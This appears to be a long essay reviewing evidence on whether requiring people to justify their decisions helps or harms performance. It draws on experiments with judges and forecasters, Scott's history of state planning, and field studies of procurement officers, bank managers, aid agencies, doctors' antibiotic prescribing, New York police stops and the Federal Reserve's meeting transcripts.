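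*Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports on a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand volunteers. The organisers randomly assigned them to answer for their accuracy, for how they reached their forecasts, for both or for neither. All three accountable groups did better than the group that answered for neither. Those who answered for accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for their method, and the gap widened over time.

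In the tournament, process accountability made forecasts more accurate than no accountability did, but less accurate than outcome accountability did. Forecasters who answered for their method also shared their knowledge more effectively, which made other people's forecasts more accurate. Their own scores do not include this benefit. Forecasters who answered for both method and accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for method alone, and shared knowledge better than those who answered for accuracy alone. The forecasting questions had definite answers within months, but where results take years or depend heavily on luck, an employer may have little to judge except the process.

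### Judges who write reasons before ruling

Courts ask for written reasons partly in the hope that writing them will restrain a judge's feelings about the people in the case. American judges say "it won't write" of a ruling that seemed right until they tried to explain it in writing. In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu (2018) tested whether writing reasons has this restraining effect on serving Chinese judges. Liu's (2016) dissertation, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, contains an earlier version with the detailed results.

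The 145 judges read about a woman who, after three men robbed her, chased their motorcycle in her car and hit it, killing one of the robbers. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in lawful self-defence or had gone too far and committed manslaughter, and to choose a sentence if they convicted her. Half also read that she was a government official and that the stolen money was a bribe, which another court would deal with. The bribe had no legal bearing on the killing, so it should not have affected the sentence.

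Some judges decided directly, some had to write their reasons first, and some had to wait one minute before deciding. The average sentences were as follows:

| How the judges decided | Bribe mentioned | Bribe not mentioned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 2.04 years | 0.74 years | 1.30 years |
| After writing reasons | 0.96 years | 0.62 years | 0.34 years |
| After a one-minute wait | 0.98 years | 0.65 years | 0.33 years |

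Writing reasons and waiting each cut the effect of the bribe by about three-quarters. Judges who wrote reasons spent an average of 322 seconds on the case, against 206 seconds for those who decided directly. The benefit may therefore have come from pausing to think, in which case a court could get it without requiring written reasons. The evidence is also thin, with only about two dozen judges in each of the six groups. The reduction after writing reasons was significant only at the 10% level, looser than the usual 5%, and the reduction after waiting narrowly missed the 10% level.

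A second case, about a theft, provides some evidence that writing reasons did not simply make judges ignore personal facts. Half the judges read that the thief had a recent conviction, which Chinese law treats as grounds for a longer sentence. The conviction added about a year to the sentence whether judges decided directly, wrote reasons first or waited.

The order of reasons and verdict also seems to matter. In an earlier experiment in the dissertation, every judge wrote reasons, some before giving a verdict and others afterwards. The case was about a poor man who had injured someone with his motorcycle while rushing his pregnant wife to hospital. The law required him to pay full compensation, but many judges would have felt sorry for him. Of the 37 judges who wrote their reasons first, 24 (65%) ordered full compensation, compared with 14 of the 44 (32%) who gave the verdict first. Both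 groups did the same writing, so the effort of writing cannot explain the gap. Writing first made judges here follow the law more closely, though a critic might still think the more lenient verdict was better.

In another of the dissertation's experiments, some judges were told that other people would read and discuss their decisions without their names attached. This had no detectable effect, but only about 50 judges took part, and the prospect of anonymous discussion may have been too weak to make them feel accountable.

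The published article adds a test in which judges had someone else write their reasons, as many judges have clerks draft their opinions, and the judges' bias grew stronger. So a court can produce complete written reasons while losing whatever benefit comes from the judge having to think of them.

Written reasons may also fail to reveal a bias. The dissertation describes an experiment by Holger Spamann and colleagues in which judges were more likely to convict an unsympathetic defendant. The reasons the judges wrote after deciding cited precedent and policy but didn't mention the defendant's character. In further experiments, Liu and Li (2019, *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*) found that Chinese judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify decisions influenced by irrelevant facts. Someone checking such an opinion for legal errors might find none.

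Some countries, including Spain and Austria, require juries to give reasons too. *Diverging Decisions?* (2025) tested several kinds of verdict form on mock jurors in a defamation case. In one experiment, 292 people deliberated in groups, and those who gave a simple verdict were more likely to find for the plaintiff than those who had to answer specific questions and give reasons. The result does not show whether the questions or the reasons made the difference. In the paper's other experiment, a form with questions but no reasons also reduced support for the plaintiff. Breaking a case into questions may itself be a disadvantage, since in earlier research cited in the paper, mock jurors judged less in line with the evidence when they received it item by item instead of as a story.

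### Which tasks, and which people

McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?*, found that giving reasons made people worse at judging the appeal of advertisements but better at estimating uncertain quantities. Most of the other results fit this division. Explaining did harm when a good choice depended on impressions that people could not easily describe, or when a pattern had exceptions. It helped when people could work out the answer from stated facts but might otherwise have been careless or swayed by something irrelevant. Basketball forecasting fits less neatly, since forecasters can state plenty of facts about two teams. Perhaps the difficulty is weighing so many facts at once.

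The effect of requiring reasons may also depend on when people must give them. Judges who write their reasons before ruling can still change their minds because they don't yet have a position to defend. But people who write reasons from memory may rely on whatever is easiest to name, as the students may have done with the jam. The best time to ask for reasons would then be before people have decided, while the evidence is still in front of them.

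Knowledge also seems to protect people from the effects of analysing their reasons. In a 1989 experiment that Wilson and colleagues describe in their paper on posters, people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, but knowledgeable people did not. The knowledgeable people thought of reasons that were more consistent with one another and with their existing attitudes. Experts can even benefit from considering counterarguments. Liu cites a study by Mussweiler and colleagues in which car experts estimated a car's price after hearing an arbitrary figure. The figure influenced them less if they had first discussed reasons against it.

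Predicting what experts will do from experiments on students is risky, however. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the same case to 31 US federal judges and 91 students at elite American law schools. The judges' decisions depended strongly on how sympathetic a party was and not on the law, while the reverse was true of the students. Anyone who had tested only the students would have concluded that written reasons did not need to correct for sympathy.

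A student who rates jam has tastes but no professional skill, so the experiment can't show how much accuracy an experienced nurse would lose if she had to justify each worry score. The loss might be larger, because she has learned to notice more than she can say, or smaller, because she has better words for what she notices. An hour-long session also can't show what happens after people have given reasons for years. With practice, they may get better at putting their judgement into words, but they may also learn which explanations their superiors accept and begin to decide accordingly. A student whose reasons are thrown away risks nothing by making a choice that is hard to defend, while a nurse or an official may risk a reprimand.

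## Histories of state planning and the loss of local practical knowledge

Historians can study demands for legibility over decades and across whole countries, which no laboratory experiment can do, but they cannot randomly assign those demands. The best-known history is *Seeing Like a State*, in which Scott argues that governments have badly damaged forests, farms and cities by making them easier to administer. He blames much of the damage on officials who ignored what local people knew. The book is about administrative legibility, so it offers only indirect evidence about requiring people to give reasons.

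### Scott's argument

Early modern rulers knew little about their subjects' land, harvests or wealth. In seventeenth-century France, the main land tax often went unpaid, and no community paid more than a third of its assessment. The crown made up the shortfall by forcing loans and billeting soldiers on towns, often ruining them. Officials who wanted a steadier income had to reduce complicated local customs to a few facts they could record.

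Scott compares these records to abridged maps, but a state can also change the territory to match the map. If a land register allows only one owner per field and the courts enforce it, one villager may become the legal owner of a field that several used to share.

A more legible system can help both the people who manage it and those who live in it. Harvesting honey from an old straw hive usually meant driving off the bees, and it often destroyed the colony. A modern hive keeps the honey in removable frames, away from the young bees, so the beekeeper can check on the colony and leave it enough honey for the winter.

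The danger comes when officials combine such simplification with what Scott calls high modernism, an uncritical confidence that experts can redesign society on scientific lines. He regards it as a faith that borrowed the authority of science. High modernists tended to judge a village or farm by whether it looked orderly. For a full-scale disaster, he argues, four conditions must occur together:

- officials have reorganised nature or society so that they can record and manage it;
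- the people in charge believe in high modernism;
- the state is authoritarian and willing to use force;
- war, revolution or economic collapse has left the population too weak to resist.

Where planners had to negotiate with organised citizens, he thinks high-modernist ideas could lead to useful reform.

These conditions explain how a government can impose a bad plan. Scott attributes the plan's faults to what it leaves out. In a work-to-rule strike, employees follow their instructions to the letter and production almost stops, because it depends on habits and improvisations that nobody has written down. A planned village or collective farm that suppresses such habits fails for the same reason.

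### What local people know

Scott uses the word *metis* for the knowledge behind these habits. When a large ship approaches a major port, the captain usually hands over to a local pilot, who knows the harbour's currents, sandbars and traffic. Much of what the pilot knows would be useless in another port. Metis is most useful in situations that resemble one another but never repeat exactly. A book can list rules of thumb for such situations, but people learn from practice when to apply them.

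Some of this knowledge is tacit. Scott retells a story from medical training about a doctor who was remarkably good at diagnosing early syphilis but did not know what he was noticing. Two colleagues watched him examine patients for several weeks, and together they worked out that he was reacting to a slight tremor of the eyes. Other doctors could then look for it too. The story is hearsay, but it illustrates how others can benefit when someone puts a skill into words.

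Other practical knowledge is easy to explain, but nobody has asked about it. In the Malaysian village where Scott did fieldwork, red ants were ruining the fruit on a prized mango tree. An elderly neighbour, Mat Isa, put out dried palm fronds for black ants to lay their eggs in, then moved the fronds to the tree as the eggs began to hatch. The black ants drove out the red ones and left the fruit alone. When Scott asked what he was doing, Mat Isa explained the plan a little reluctantly, because he thought it too ordinary to discuss. Scott doubts that most agricultural officials would have thought to ask.

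A rule that people may act only on what they can explain would have stopped the doctor from using his skill. Mat Isa could still have used his, and officials who asked for his reasons would have learned something. Scott counts both men's knowledge as metis, so the fact that a scheme destroyed metis doesn't show that the people who had it couldn't have explained what they knew.

People can also know that something works without knowing why. By the sixteenth century, healers in India, China, the Middle East and Europe were protecting people against smallpox by infecting them with material from mild cases. According to Scott, 1% to 3% of those treated died, compared with one or two in every six people in an epidemic. A rule requiring healers to justify the treatment would have ruled it out if they had to explain how it worked, but not if a record of results was enough. How much such a rule harms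 performance therefore depends partly on what it accepts as a reason.

### German forests

Scott opens the book with forestry in Prussia and Saxony, where officials in the late eighteenth century feared a shortage of wood. To count the trees on a sample plot, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann had assistants walk across it with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They put a nail in every tree, then subtracted the nails left over from the number they had started with to get the count for each size. Mathematicians calculated how much wood a standard tree of each size contained, so foresters could use tables to estimate the timber in a whole forest.

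After recording the forest, the foresters remade it to be easier to count and manage. They cleared the undergrowth and planted trees of the same age in straight rows, often all Norway spruce. Workers with little experience could look after such a forest by following a few rules.

Scott calls the first crop a resounding success at producing timber. But peasants lost the grazing, food and medicines that the old forest had given them, and timber figures don't include that loss. Timber production later fell too, though spruce could take 80 years to mature, so problems with the second planting took about a century to become obvious. Scott quotes the forester Richard Plochmann, who put the loss of production at 20% to 30% over two or three generations of pure spruce. According to Scott, the first crop had lived off nutrients that built up under the old mixed forest, and foresters had stopped the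 soil from recovering by clearing away dead wood and undergrowth.

Other specialists doubt that the decline was widespread. Concern about it dates from a 1923 report by a German researcher, Wiedemann, on ailing second and third crops of spruce in Saxony. The forester Julian Evans, in *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry*, attributes much of that trouble to planting spruce where it did not suit the site. According to Powers (1999), in *On the sustainable productivity of planted forests*, the channels left by the roots of the old hardwood trees gradually clogged on badly drained clay. Water then collected in the soil, and the spruce grew only shallow roots, which dried out in a drought. On better-drained land, the decline either did not occur or was confined to soil that people had already worn out.

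Powers also cites a 1975 review by Stone, who concluded that the reported declines were often "more mythical than real". Where foresters had kept detailed records, the second generation had usually grown better than the first. *Evidence of productivity changes*, a review published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, reports that later investigations did not confirm an extensive problem in Germany. It adds that foresters have mostly compared successive crops where they already suspected trouble, so the older data may exaggerate how common declines are. Plochmann's figure may be right for some sites, but it should not be treated as an average for German spruce.

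Comparing crops planted decades apart is also difficult because growing conditions change. Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues (2018) found in *Wood density reduced while wood volume growth accelerated in Central European forests* that these forests have grown faster since 1870, which they attribute to warmer weather, longer growing seasons and other effects of climate change. Faster growth could hide some damage to the soil. The wood has also become less dense, so volume figures overstate the gain. On long-measured plots in south-western Sweden, second-generation spruce produced about 40% more wood in its first 40 years than the first generation had, probably in part because air pollution had added nitrogen to the soil.

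Plantations in other countries give a wider range of results:

| Plantation | Crops compared | Change in wood produced |
|---|---|---|
| Norway spruce, Germany (Plochmann's estimate) | Over two or three generations | −20% to −30% |
| Norway spruce, south-western Sweden | First and second, to age 40 | About +40% |
| Radiata pine, South Australia | First and second | About −30% |
| Chinese fir, China | First and second | About −10% |
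| Chinese fir, China | Second and third | Up to −40% |
| Patula pine, Swaziland, on most soils | Second and third | +11% |

The Australian decline is well documented, and foresters found its cause. They had been burning the branches left over from felling, which destroyed organic matter, and weeds had invaded the cleared ground. FAO reports that after they changed these practices and planted better stock, the second and third crops of pine grew substantially better than the first. Foresters in Swaziland also grew a single species and felled large areas at once, but they left the branches on the ground, and yields held up for three crops over most of the forest. So at least some of the losses came from how foresters treated the soil, which they could change without giving up a uniform, easily managed forest.

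Records also helped foresters find the Australian problem by letting them compare maps of the second crop's growth with maps of the first. Local customs could also harm the trees. Stone listed the gathering of fallen leaves and needles, practiced for decades in parts of Europe, among the causes of poor growth.

Scott also argues that uniform forests are fragile, because one pest or storm can destroy trees that are all alike. A recent dieback in Germany gives this some support. In *Science*, the journalist Gabriel Popkin described a couple whose hillside of neat spruce died within about four years, part of a huge dieback brought on by climate change (extracted in Organikos' *The New Forestry In Germany*, 2022). Powers disputes the general claim, finding no clear link between a forest's variety and its resistance to pests. He traces most outbreaks to trees already under stress, for example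 from overcrowding. Drought is another such stress, so the dieback doesn't show how much of the damage came from uniform planting and how much from growing spruce in places that have become too hot and dry for it.

### Tanzanian villages

Tanzania's first president, Julius Nyerere, wanted to develop the country through farming and self-reliance instead of foreign aid and industry, as Good Authority's *What can you learn from a book about a historical policy* explains. His government planned to move scattered rural households into large villages, where people would farm together. *Self-reliance and the state* (Lal 2014) describes how the government called for volunteers in 1967, then made resettlement compulsory in 1973. By the late 1970s the policy had unravelled. According to a United Nations University account, the programme moved millions of people in a relatively short time. Its stated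 purpose was to make it easier to provide water, medical care and primary schools, though whether that required large villages is debatable.

Resettlement could waste local knowledge even if no official meant to suppress it. A farmer knows the soil, weather and pests of particular fields, and some of that knowledge no longer applies on new land. This would be true even of a farmer who could have given a clear reason for every decision on the old fields.

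Farming did badly in the years that followed, and Tanzania had to import large amounts of grain in the mid-1970s. It is hard to say how much the villages contributed to this. According to another United Nations University account, agricultural output had already stagnated during the first decade of independence, before the new policy took effect, although the economy as a whole was growing. The forced moves then coincided with drought and a steep rise in the price of imported oil. Simply comparing harvests before and after the moves therefore cannot separate the effect of the villages from these other problems.

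The way officials carried out the policy would probably have caused trouble anyway. The economists Makamu and Kazianga, who used survey data to study its later effects on farming, write that its unclear goals, haste and occasional coercion made any short-term improvement unlikely. If soldiers or officials moved a family in the wrong month, the family could miss a planting season, however sensible the new village was. The government had promoted large villages since 1967, and the main change in 1973 was that it began to force people into them. If harvests had failed only after that change, coercion would be a more likely cause than legibility, but the drought makes this comparison unreliable.

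Specialists also disagree about whether high modernism is the right explanation for the policy. In endorsements reproduced by the bookseller AbeBooks, Scott ranks *Government of Development* (2014), Leander Schneider's history of the policy, above all other studies of villagisation, and the historian James Brennan praises its evidence for the policy's "peculiar, personalized, and self-destructive aspects". To the extent that the policy failed because of the peculiarities of one government, it is weaker evidence about legible schemes in general.

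### Learning from failures

Scott, whose book is subtitled *How Certain Schemes to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed*, chose schemes that had failed. Failures alone cannot show how risky legibility is, because successful schemes may also have relied on it. Most modern states keep land registers, count their people and enforce standard measures, usually without disaster.

Scott calls such records "unremarkable tools of modern statecraft" and grants that they made public health measures and relief for the poor possible. A health ministry cannot send enough vaccine to a district if it doesn't know how many people live there. Standard measures also help buyers and sellers who are strangers to each other. His four conditions are meant to explain why the same tools do good in one country and harm in another.

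The conditions in Scott's theory make it hard to test. In the worst cases they all occurred together, so nobody can tell how much of the harm came from legibility and how much from force. The theory implies that a legible scheme would do much less damage where people are free to protest. A fair test would compare similar schemes in countries with more and less freedom, including schemes that succeeded. Scott did not select his cases for such a comparison.

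What should count as performance is also unclear, because officials and local people often wanted different things. A spruce forest could give treasury officials the timber they wanted but leave villagers without grazing for their cows. Part of what looks like a loss of performance is therefore a transfer of benefits from one group to another.

Some readers object that Scott romanticises local knowledge. He replies that such knowledge often goes along with domination and exclusion, and that guilds and other groups have kept useful skills to themselves. He does not mourn every lost skill. Few people need to know how to make fire with flint once they have matches, and he is sure that Mat Isa would have used a cheap pesticide if the local shop had sold one. Scott also rejects the charge that he is attacking government itself. He says that the state is the basis of people's freedoms as well as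 their unfreedoms, and that his target is authoritarian states with utopian plans.

Some economists, including Brad DeLong, have also found the book close to Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners can never gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people, whereas market prices put it to use. Scott rejects Hayek's conclusion, arguing that large companies and markets impose uniformity too, though for them "simplification must pay". If he is right, local knowledge is at risk in private firms as well as in ministries.

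### Imposing order and asking for reasons

In both histories, officials mostly imposed a new arrangement without asking anyone for reasons. German foresters did not require peasants to justify how they used the woods, and Tanzanian officials did not move families for failing to explain how they farmed. Local people lost the power to decide, whereas a requirement to give reasons would have let them keep it, so these cases cannot show how much such a requirement reduces performance. Studies that measure how reporting rules change officials' work provide better evidence. Economists have also modelled organisations in which some information cannot pass upward.

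The histories illustrate how a record can lead people to neglect whatever it omits. The foresters' tables covered saleable wood but not undergrowth, and the foresters then cleared the undergrowth. If hospital forms had no place for a nurse's unexplained worry, managers who saw only the forms might decide that such worry was not useful. This is more likely if the people who read the records also set the rules.

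In the Australian plantations, the first crop grew well and the damage appeared only in the second. A one-year trial of requiring reasons for decisions could likewise miss harm to performance if experienced staff still had their old skills but trainees were not acquiring them.

Factories come closer to a reason requirement, because managers there tried to put workers' knowledge into words. The American engineer Frederick Taylor proposed that managers collect what workers knew and turn it into rules. Scott grants that the results were often remarkably efficient, as in the early Ford plants. He gives more weight to a later attempt to run machine tools from programmed instructions, which left out the adjustments that experienced workers made for worn parts or changes in temperature. One operator complained that "all you can do automatically is produce scrap." Engineers eventually found ways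 to program or work around much of what the early systems left out, and computer-controlled machine tools are now standard in manufacturing, although skilled people still set them up.

Scott also draws on the economist Stephen Marglin, who argued that factory owners might prefer a less efficient method if it gave them more control. Cottage weavers set their own pace and handled the raw materials out of the owner's sight, so even an efficient weaver might earn the owner little. Managers may likewise want written reasons to supervise people whose work they cannot otherwise judge. They could then keep the requirement even if it made decisions somewhat worse, so the fact that an organisation still has it is not good evidence that it improves decisions.

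## Field studies of reporting and justification rules in organisations

In Scott's cases, the effect of legibility cannot be separated from the effects of force, drought and poor planning. Economists and political scientists have since measured the effects of smaller changes within organisations, sometimes by randomly choosing which offices got a new rule. Four of these studies compare officials or bank staff who had more or less freedom from approval, reporting and supervision, and more freedom mostly went with better results. Three others cover doctors, police officers and central bankers who had to write down their reasons or expose them to outsiders, which seems mostly to have helped.

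### Approval and paperwork

Researchers can measure the cost of control in public purchasing by comparing what different officials pay for the same item. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 600 purchasing officers in Punjab, Pakistan. An officer buying pens for a school usually had to collect three quotes and take the cheapest. After delivery, the officer took the paperwork to the local branch of the Accountant General, a federal monitoring agency, which could pay the supplier or demand more documents. When the researchers asked what would hurt an officer's career, officers called incomplete paperwork a severe problem much more often than overpaying.

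The researchers randomly gave some officers more autonomy. These officers got 100,000 rupees (about $1,000) that they could spend without prior approval. For other purchases, the government issued a checklist that limited which documents the monitors could demand. A second group of officers could win bonuses for getting value for money, a third had both the autonomy and the bonuses, and a fourth had neither. Across more than 20,000 purchases of standard goods such as printing paper, autonomy lowered prices by 9% without lowering quality. Bonuses alone lowered them by 3%, which could have been due to chance.

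The saving depended on the monitor. In some districts, monitors held back many approvals until the end of the financial year, when officers were about to lose any unspent money. Autonomy lowered prices by up to 20% under these monitors but made no difference under prompt ones. So the officers seem to have gained mainly by avoiding delay, and perhaps demands for bribes, rather than by avoiding the work of documenting their purchases.

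Officers still had to document their purchases. Auditors could examine the cash purchases after the year ended, and the checklist listed exactly which papers officers needed for the rest. Officers in the comparison group had named unclear requirements as one of the three main causes of poor value. A fixed demand for documents may therefore harm performance less than an open-ended one, but the experiment cannot confirm this because officers got the cash and the checklist together.

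The main doubt is about the long run. VoxDev's *Autonomy* points out that greater freedom may attract dishonest people to the job, though it may also attract better applicants for monitor positions. The autonomy lasted only one year, which was too short to see either effect.

A judgement about a borrower is harder to document than a purchase of paper. Skrastins and Vig (2019), in *How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production*, studied a state-owned Indian bank with about 2,000 branches. Under a head-office rule, a branch got a more senior manager and an extra layer of management if its loans and deposits stayed above a threshold for two years, and lost a layer if they fell below it. About 500 branches gained or lost a layer between 1999 and 2006.

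The researchers looked at first-time personal loans that were small enough for a junior manager to approve in any branch. An extra layer did not take away the junior manager's authority to approve these loans, but it added a superior who could overrule the decision. The results for small loans were as follows:

| Measure | Average | Change with an extra layer |
|---|---|---|
| New lending per branch each quarter | 1.18 million rupees | −9.9% |
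| Number of new borrowers | 24.5 | −4.5% |
| Size of loan | 56,000 rupees | −5.4% |
| Loans at least 60 days late within a year | 5.0% | +1.0 percentage point |
| Return on loans | 7.0% | −1.0 percentage point |

Loan sizes within a branch also became more alike, with the interquartile range narrowing by 12.3%. A junior manager who has met two applicants with the same income and collateral may sense that one is more reliable and lend that person more. If the manager stops using that impression, both get similar loans. The harm was smaller among previous borrowers, whose repayment records were already on file. Both results suggest that the extra layer made the bank lose information that was hard to put on a form.

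Lending improved for larger loans. Before a branch gained a layer, it had to post applications for these loans to a regional or higher office, where a decision took about two months instead of ten days. Afterwards the branch manager could decide on some of them. The chance that a branch made a larger loan in a given quarter rose by 3.3 percentage points, or about a fifth, and the terms varied more between borrowers. These gains did not make up for the branch's losses on small loans.

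Head office did not choose the branches at random, and a branch that has grown for two years may simply be running out of good borrowers. Skrastins and Vig found no sign of decline before the change, and the results held when they compared each branch with others in the same district and quarter. But upgraded branches also received more staff, so the extra layer was not the only change. The researchers also could not measure the effect on the whole bank, which became more profitable over the period. Regional offices may have done better work once they had fewer applications to read.

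The damage was smaller in states where more customers had paid bribes for banking services, and the estimates suggest it disappeared in the most corrupt states. A superior who can overrule a junior manager can also stop the manager from taking bribes for loans. In Punjab, by contrast, officers gained most from autonomy where the monitors themselves were the problem. Before adding a check, an organisation therefore needs to know whether the checker is more trustworthy than the person being checked.

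### Reporting to headquarters

Aid agencies often judge their field staff from another continent. In *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, Honig (2018) argues that agencies afraid of losing their funding set targets they can report to politicians, and that these targets restrict what field staff can do. Honig gathered success ratings for more than 9,000 projects that nine agencies ran between 1994 and 2013, and scored each agency's autonomy using international surveys of agency practices, such as whether the agency used the recipient government's own purchasing systems.

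All the agencies did worse in unstable countries, but the less autonomous the agency, the more its ratings fell. Honig compared predicted ratings, on a scale from 1 to 6, for a fairly stable country, such as Armenia in 2014, and a fairly unstable one, such as Nigeria. The least autonomous agency's rating was more than half a point lower in the unstable country, compared with about 0.06 lower for the most autonomous agency.

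Honig's explanation is that staff in an unstable country must often act on judgements they cannot prove to headquarters. In his example, a youth training project depends on a government minister. A well-informed field worker may sense that the minister is about to lose his job, and start involving career civil servants instead. An agency that demands proof will lose the chance to act early. Its staff may also stop looking for such information. One USAID employee told Honig that few of her colleagues learned much about life outside the embassy, because they had no way to use what they learned.

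Honig compared two projects to improve local government in South Africa in the mid-2000s. USAID, the American aid agency, sent trainers to hold sessions and counted the people who came, a measure someone involved called "bums on seats". DFID, the British aid agency, placed advisers in municipal offices for two or three years and let them choose the goals they would report on. DFID's project did more good, though it was not a great success. Even some of the people who ran USAID's training thought it was failing.

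Both agencies required reports. USAID's staff had to meet numerical targets, while DFID's advisers could describe their work and were, in one person's words, free of the "numbers game". An adviser who writes that a billing system is failing because two departments keep separate records is giving something close to legible reasons. The South African case is therefore better evidence against fixed targets than against asking people to explain themselves.

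The statistical results have other weaknesses. Many of the ratings came from the agencies' own staff or evaluation offices, although the pattern remained when Honig accounted for who had done the evaluation. Agencies may also use the scale differently, so the analysis can show how steeply each agency's ratings fell but not which agency did best in a given country. With only nine agencies, some difference other than autonomy could explain the pattern. The sample included only agencies that would share their data, and none of the ten with the lowest autonomy scores, such as USAID.

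Outside scrutiny may improve performance if it leaves staff free to act. In *When Does Transparency Improve Performance?*, Honig, Lall and Parks (2019) draw on 23,000 aid projects in 148 countries to argue that giving the public a right to request an agency's records improves its performance, but only if someone can stop officials from evading the requests. Such a policy sets no target for field workers, but they know that an outsider may read their files.

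For *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (2018), Rasul and Rogger used independent engineers' assessments of 4,700 Nigerian government projects, so they did not have to rely on agencies' opinions of their own work. Most of the projects were construction, such as roads and buildings, according to *Managing bureaucrats*, their IGC summary. They also surveyed the 63 organisations responsible for the projects on how they managed staff.

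In the 2013 version of their paper, Rasul and Rogger estimated that completion rates were 18% higher where staff autonomy was one standard deviation greater, which is roughly the difference between an average organisation and one ahead of five-sixths of the others. Completion rates were 14% lower where incentives and monitoring were stronger by the same amount. But managers may give more freedom to people who already do good work and monitor projects already in trouble more closely, which would produce the same figures even if autonomy and monitoring had no effect.

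Rasul, Rogger and Martin Williams later found a similar pattern in Ghana's civil service, where the link between monitoring and unfinished work was weaker for tasks that managers could define clearly in advance. This fits the aid results, since a clear task requires less judgement from the person doing it.

### Writing down the grounds for a decision

Antibiotics do nothing for colds and most other coughs, yet doctors often prescribe them. Many of these doctors already know the guidelines, so more teaching may not help. In a trial published in 2016, Daniella Meeker and colleagues tried social pressure instead. The trial included 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, according to MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*.

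In practices randomly chosen for the justification scheme, the computer system prompted clinicians to explain any antibiotic prescription for a respiratory illness that did not call for one. ECRI's *Stopping Behavioral Interventions May Cause Rebound in Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) reports that they had to answer in their own words. Colleagues could read the answer in the patient's record. Clinicians who left the box blank could still prescribe, but a note that there was no justification would then appear in the record.

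The researchers also tested two schemes that asked for no reasons. In one, the computer suggested other treatments. In the other, clinicians received a monthly email comparing their prescribing with that of the colleagues who gave the fewest unnecessary antibiotics. Balbi, in *Interventions Cut Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing*, gives the rates for the three schemes, which appear here beside those for the comparison practices:

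| Scheme | Unnecessary prescribing at the start | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 13% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22% | 6% |
| Written justification | 23% | 5% |
| Comparison with colleagues | 20% | 4% |

Unnecessary prescribing fell sharply even among clinicians without a scheme, perhaps because every clinician had received some training and knew that researchers were watching. Requiring written justification cut it by a further 7.0 percentage points, and comparing clinicians with their colleagues cut it by a further 5.2. Suggesting alternatives appeared to cut it by almost as much as comparison did, but the researchers could not rule out chance.

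This is the best evidence among the seven studies that a reason requirement can improve decisions at work. The researchers assigned practices at random, the clinicians kept the power to decide, and there were guidelines for judging the prescriptions. However, the clinicians were volunteers who already prescribed relatively few antibiotics. Comparing clinicians with their colleagues also worked nearly as well, so much of the benefit was available without asking for reasons.

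Comparing clinicians with their colleagues had a longer-lasting effect than requiring written justification. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* describes a follow-up covering 7,489 visits in the year after all the schemes ended. Unnecessary antibiotic prescribing rose from 6% to 10% in practices that had used written justification, but only from 5% to 6% in those that had used peer comparison. It fell from 14% to 12% in practices that had used no scheme. Explaining often helps people learn in the laboratory, but here it seems to have worked mainly as a deterrent or a reminder, since most of the benefit disappeared once the prompt was removed.

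Other trials give some support for accountability in prescribing. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of randomised trials in children, found that schemes based on accountability and feedback reduced unnecessary prescribing more consistently than schemes based on communication training or diagnostic tests.

Prescribing rates can't show whether the prompt also deterred good decisions. The researchers counted prescriptions for diagnoses that do not normally call for antibiotics, so almost any fall looked like an improvement. But a doctor who senses that a patient with an apparent cold is more seriously ill may decide against antibiotics because the prescription would be awkward to defend. A doctor could also avoid the prompt by recording a different diagnosis, and the figures would then improve more than the prescribing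 did.

The same problem is more acute in police stops, because the law already forbids acting on a hunch. An American police officer may stop someone on reasonable suspicion of a crime, but must be able to point to specific facts that justify the stop. New York's officers had recorded these facts mainly by ticking boxes on a form, including one for "furtive movements". In 2011 they made nearly 700,000 stops, and nearly nine in ten ended without an arrest or a summons. In March 2013, their commanders ordered them to describe the grounds for each stop in writing, as well as ticking the boxes.

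*Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform* (Jonathan Mummolo, 2018) used the department's records to compare stops before and after the order. The share of stops that produced evidence of the suspected crime rose immediately. In interviews, officers told Mummolo that they took the order as a sign of closer scrutiny from their superiors and became more cautious.

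A gradual trend could not produce such a sudden jump. But the order covered the whole city, so there was no comparison group of similar officers who were not subject to it. A federal trial over the legality of the department's stops began the same month and may also have made officers cautious. Even if the order caused the entire jump, the study cannot separate the effect of having to write a description from the effect of expecting a superior to read it.

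The success rate may also rise while officers find fewer weapons. Suppose that officers find 20 weapons in 1,000 stops, and that after a new rule they find 12 in 300. The success rate has doubled from 2% to 4%, and 692 fewer people have gone through a fruitless stop, but officers have found eight fewer weapons. Whether the rule improved performance depends on how many fruitless stops it is worth making to find one more weapon.

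The success rate rose when officers dropped the stops they could not explain, so those stops were probably less productive on average than the ones they kept. If officers could recognise criminals by signs they were unable to describe, the rate should have fallen. Some of the hunches they gave up may still have been good. Recorded crime in New York did not surge as the number of stops fell below 50,000 in 2014, but too much else was changing in the city for that to settle the question.

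### Reasoning on the record

Until 1993, most members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, believed that staff recorded over the tapes of their meetings after writing the minutes. That year they learned that the staff had been keeping transcripts, and the committee agreed to publish these after five years. Members had always given one another reasons, but the public would now be able to read them too. The committee's chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that members would not voice half-formed but useful ideas if the public would soon hear them.

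Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, tested this with software that identifies topics from the words people use. They compared newer and longer-serving members before and after the change. Newer members had more of a reputation to build, so publication should have affected them more.

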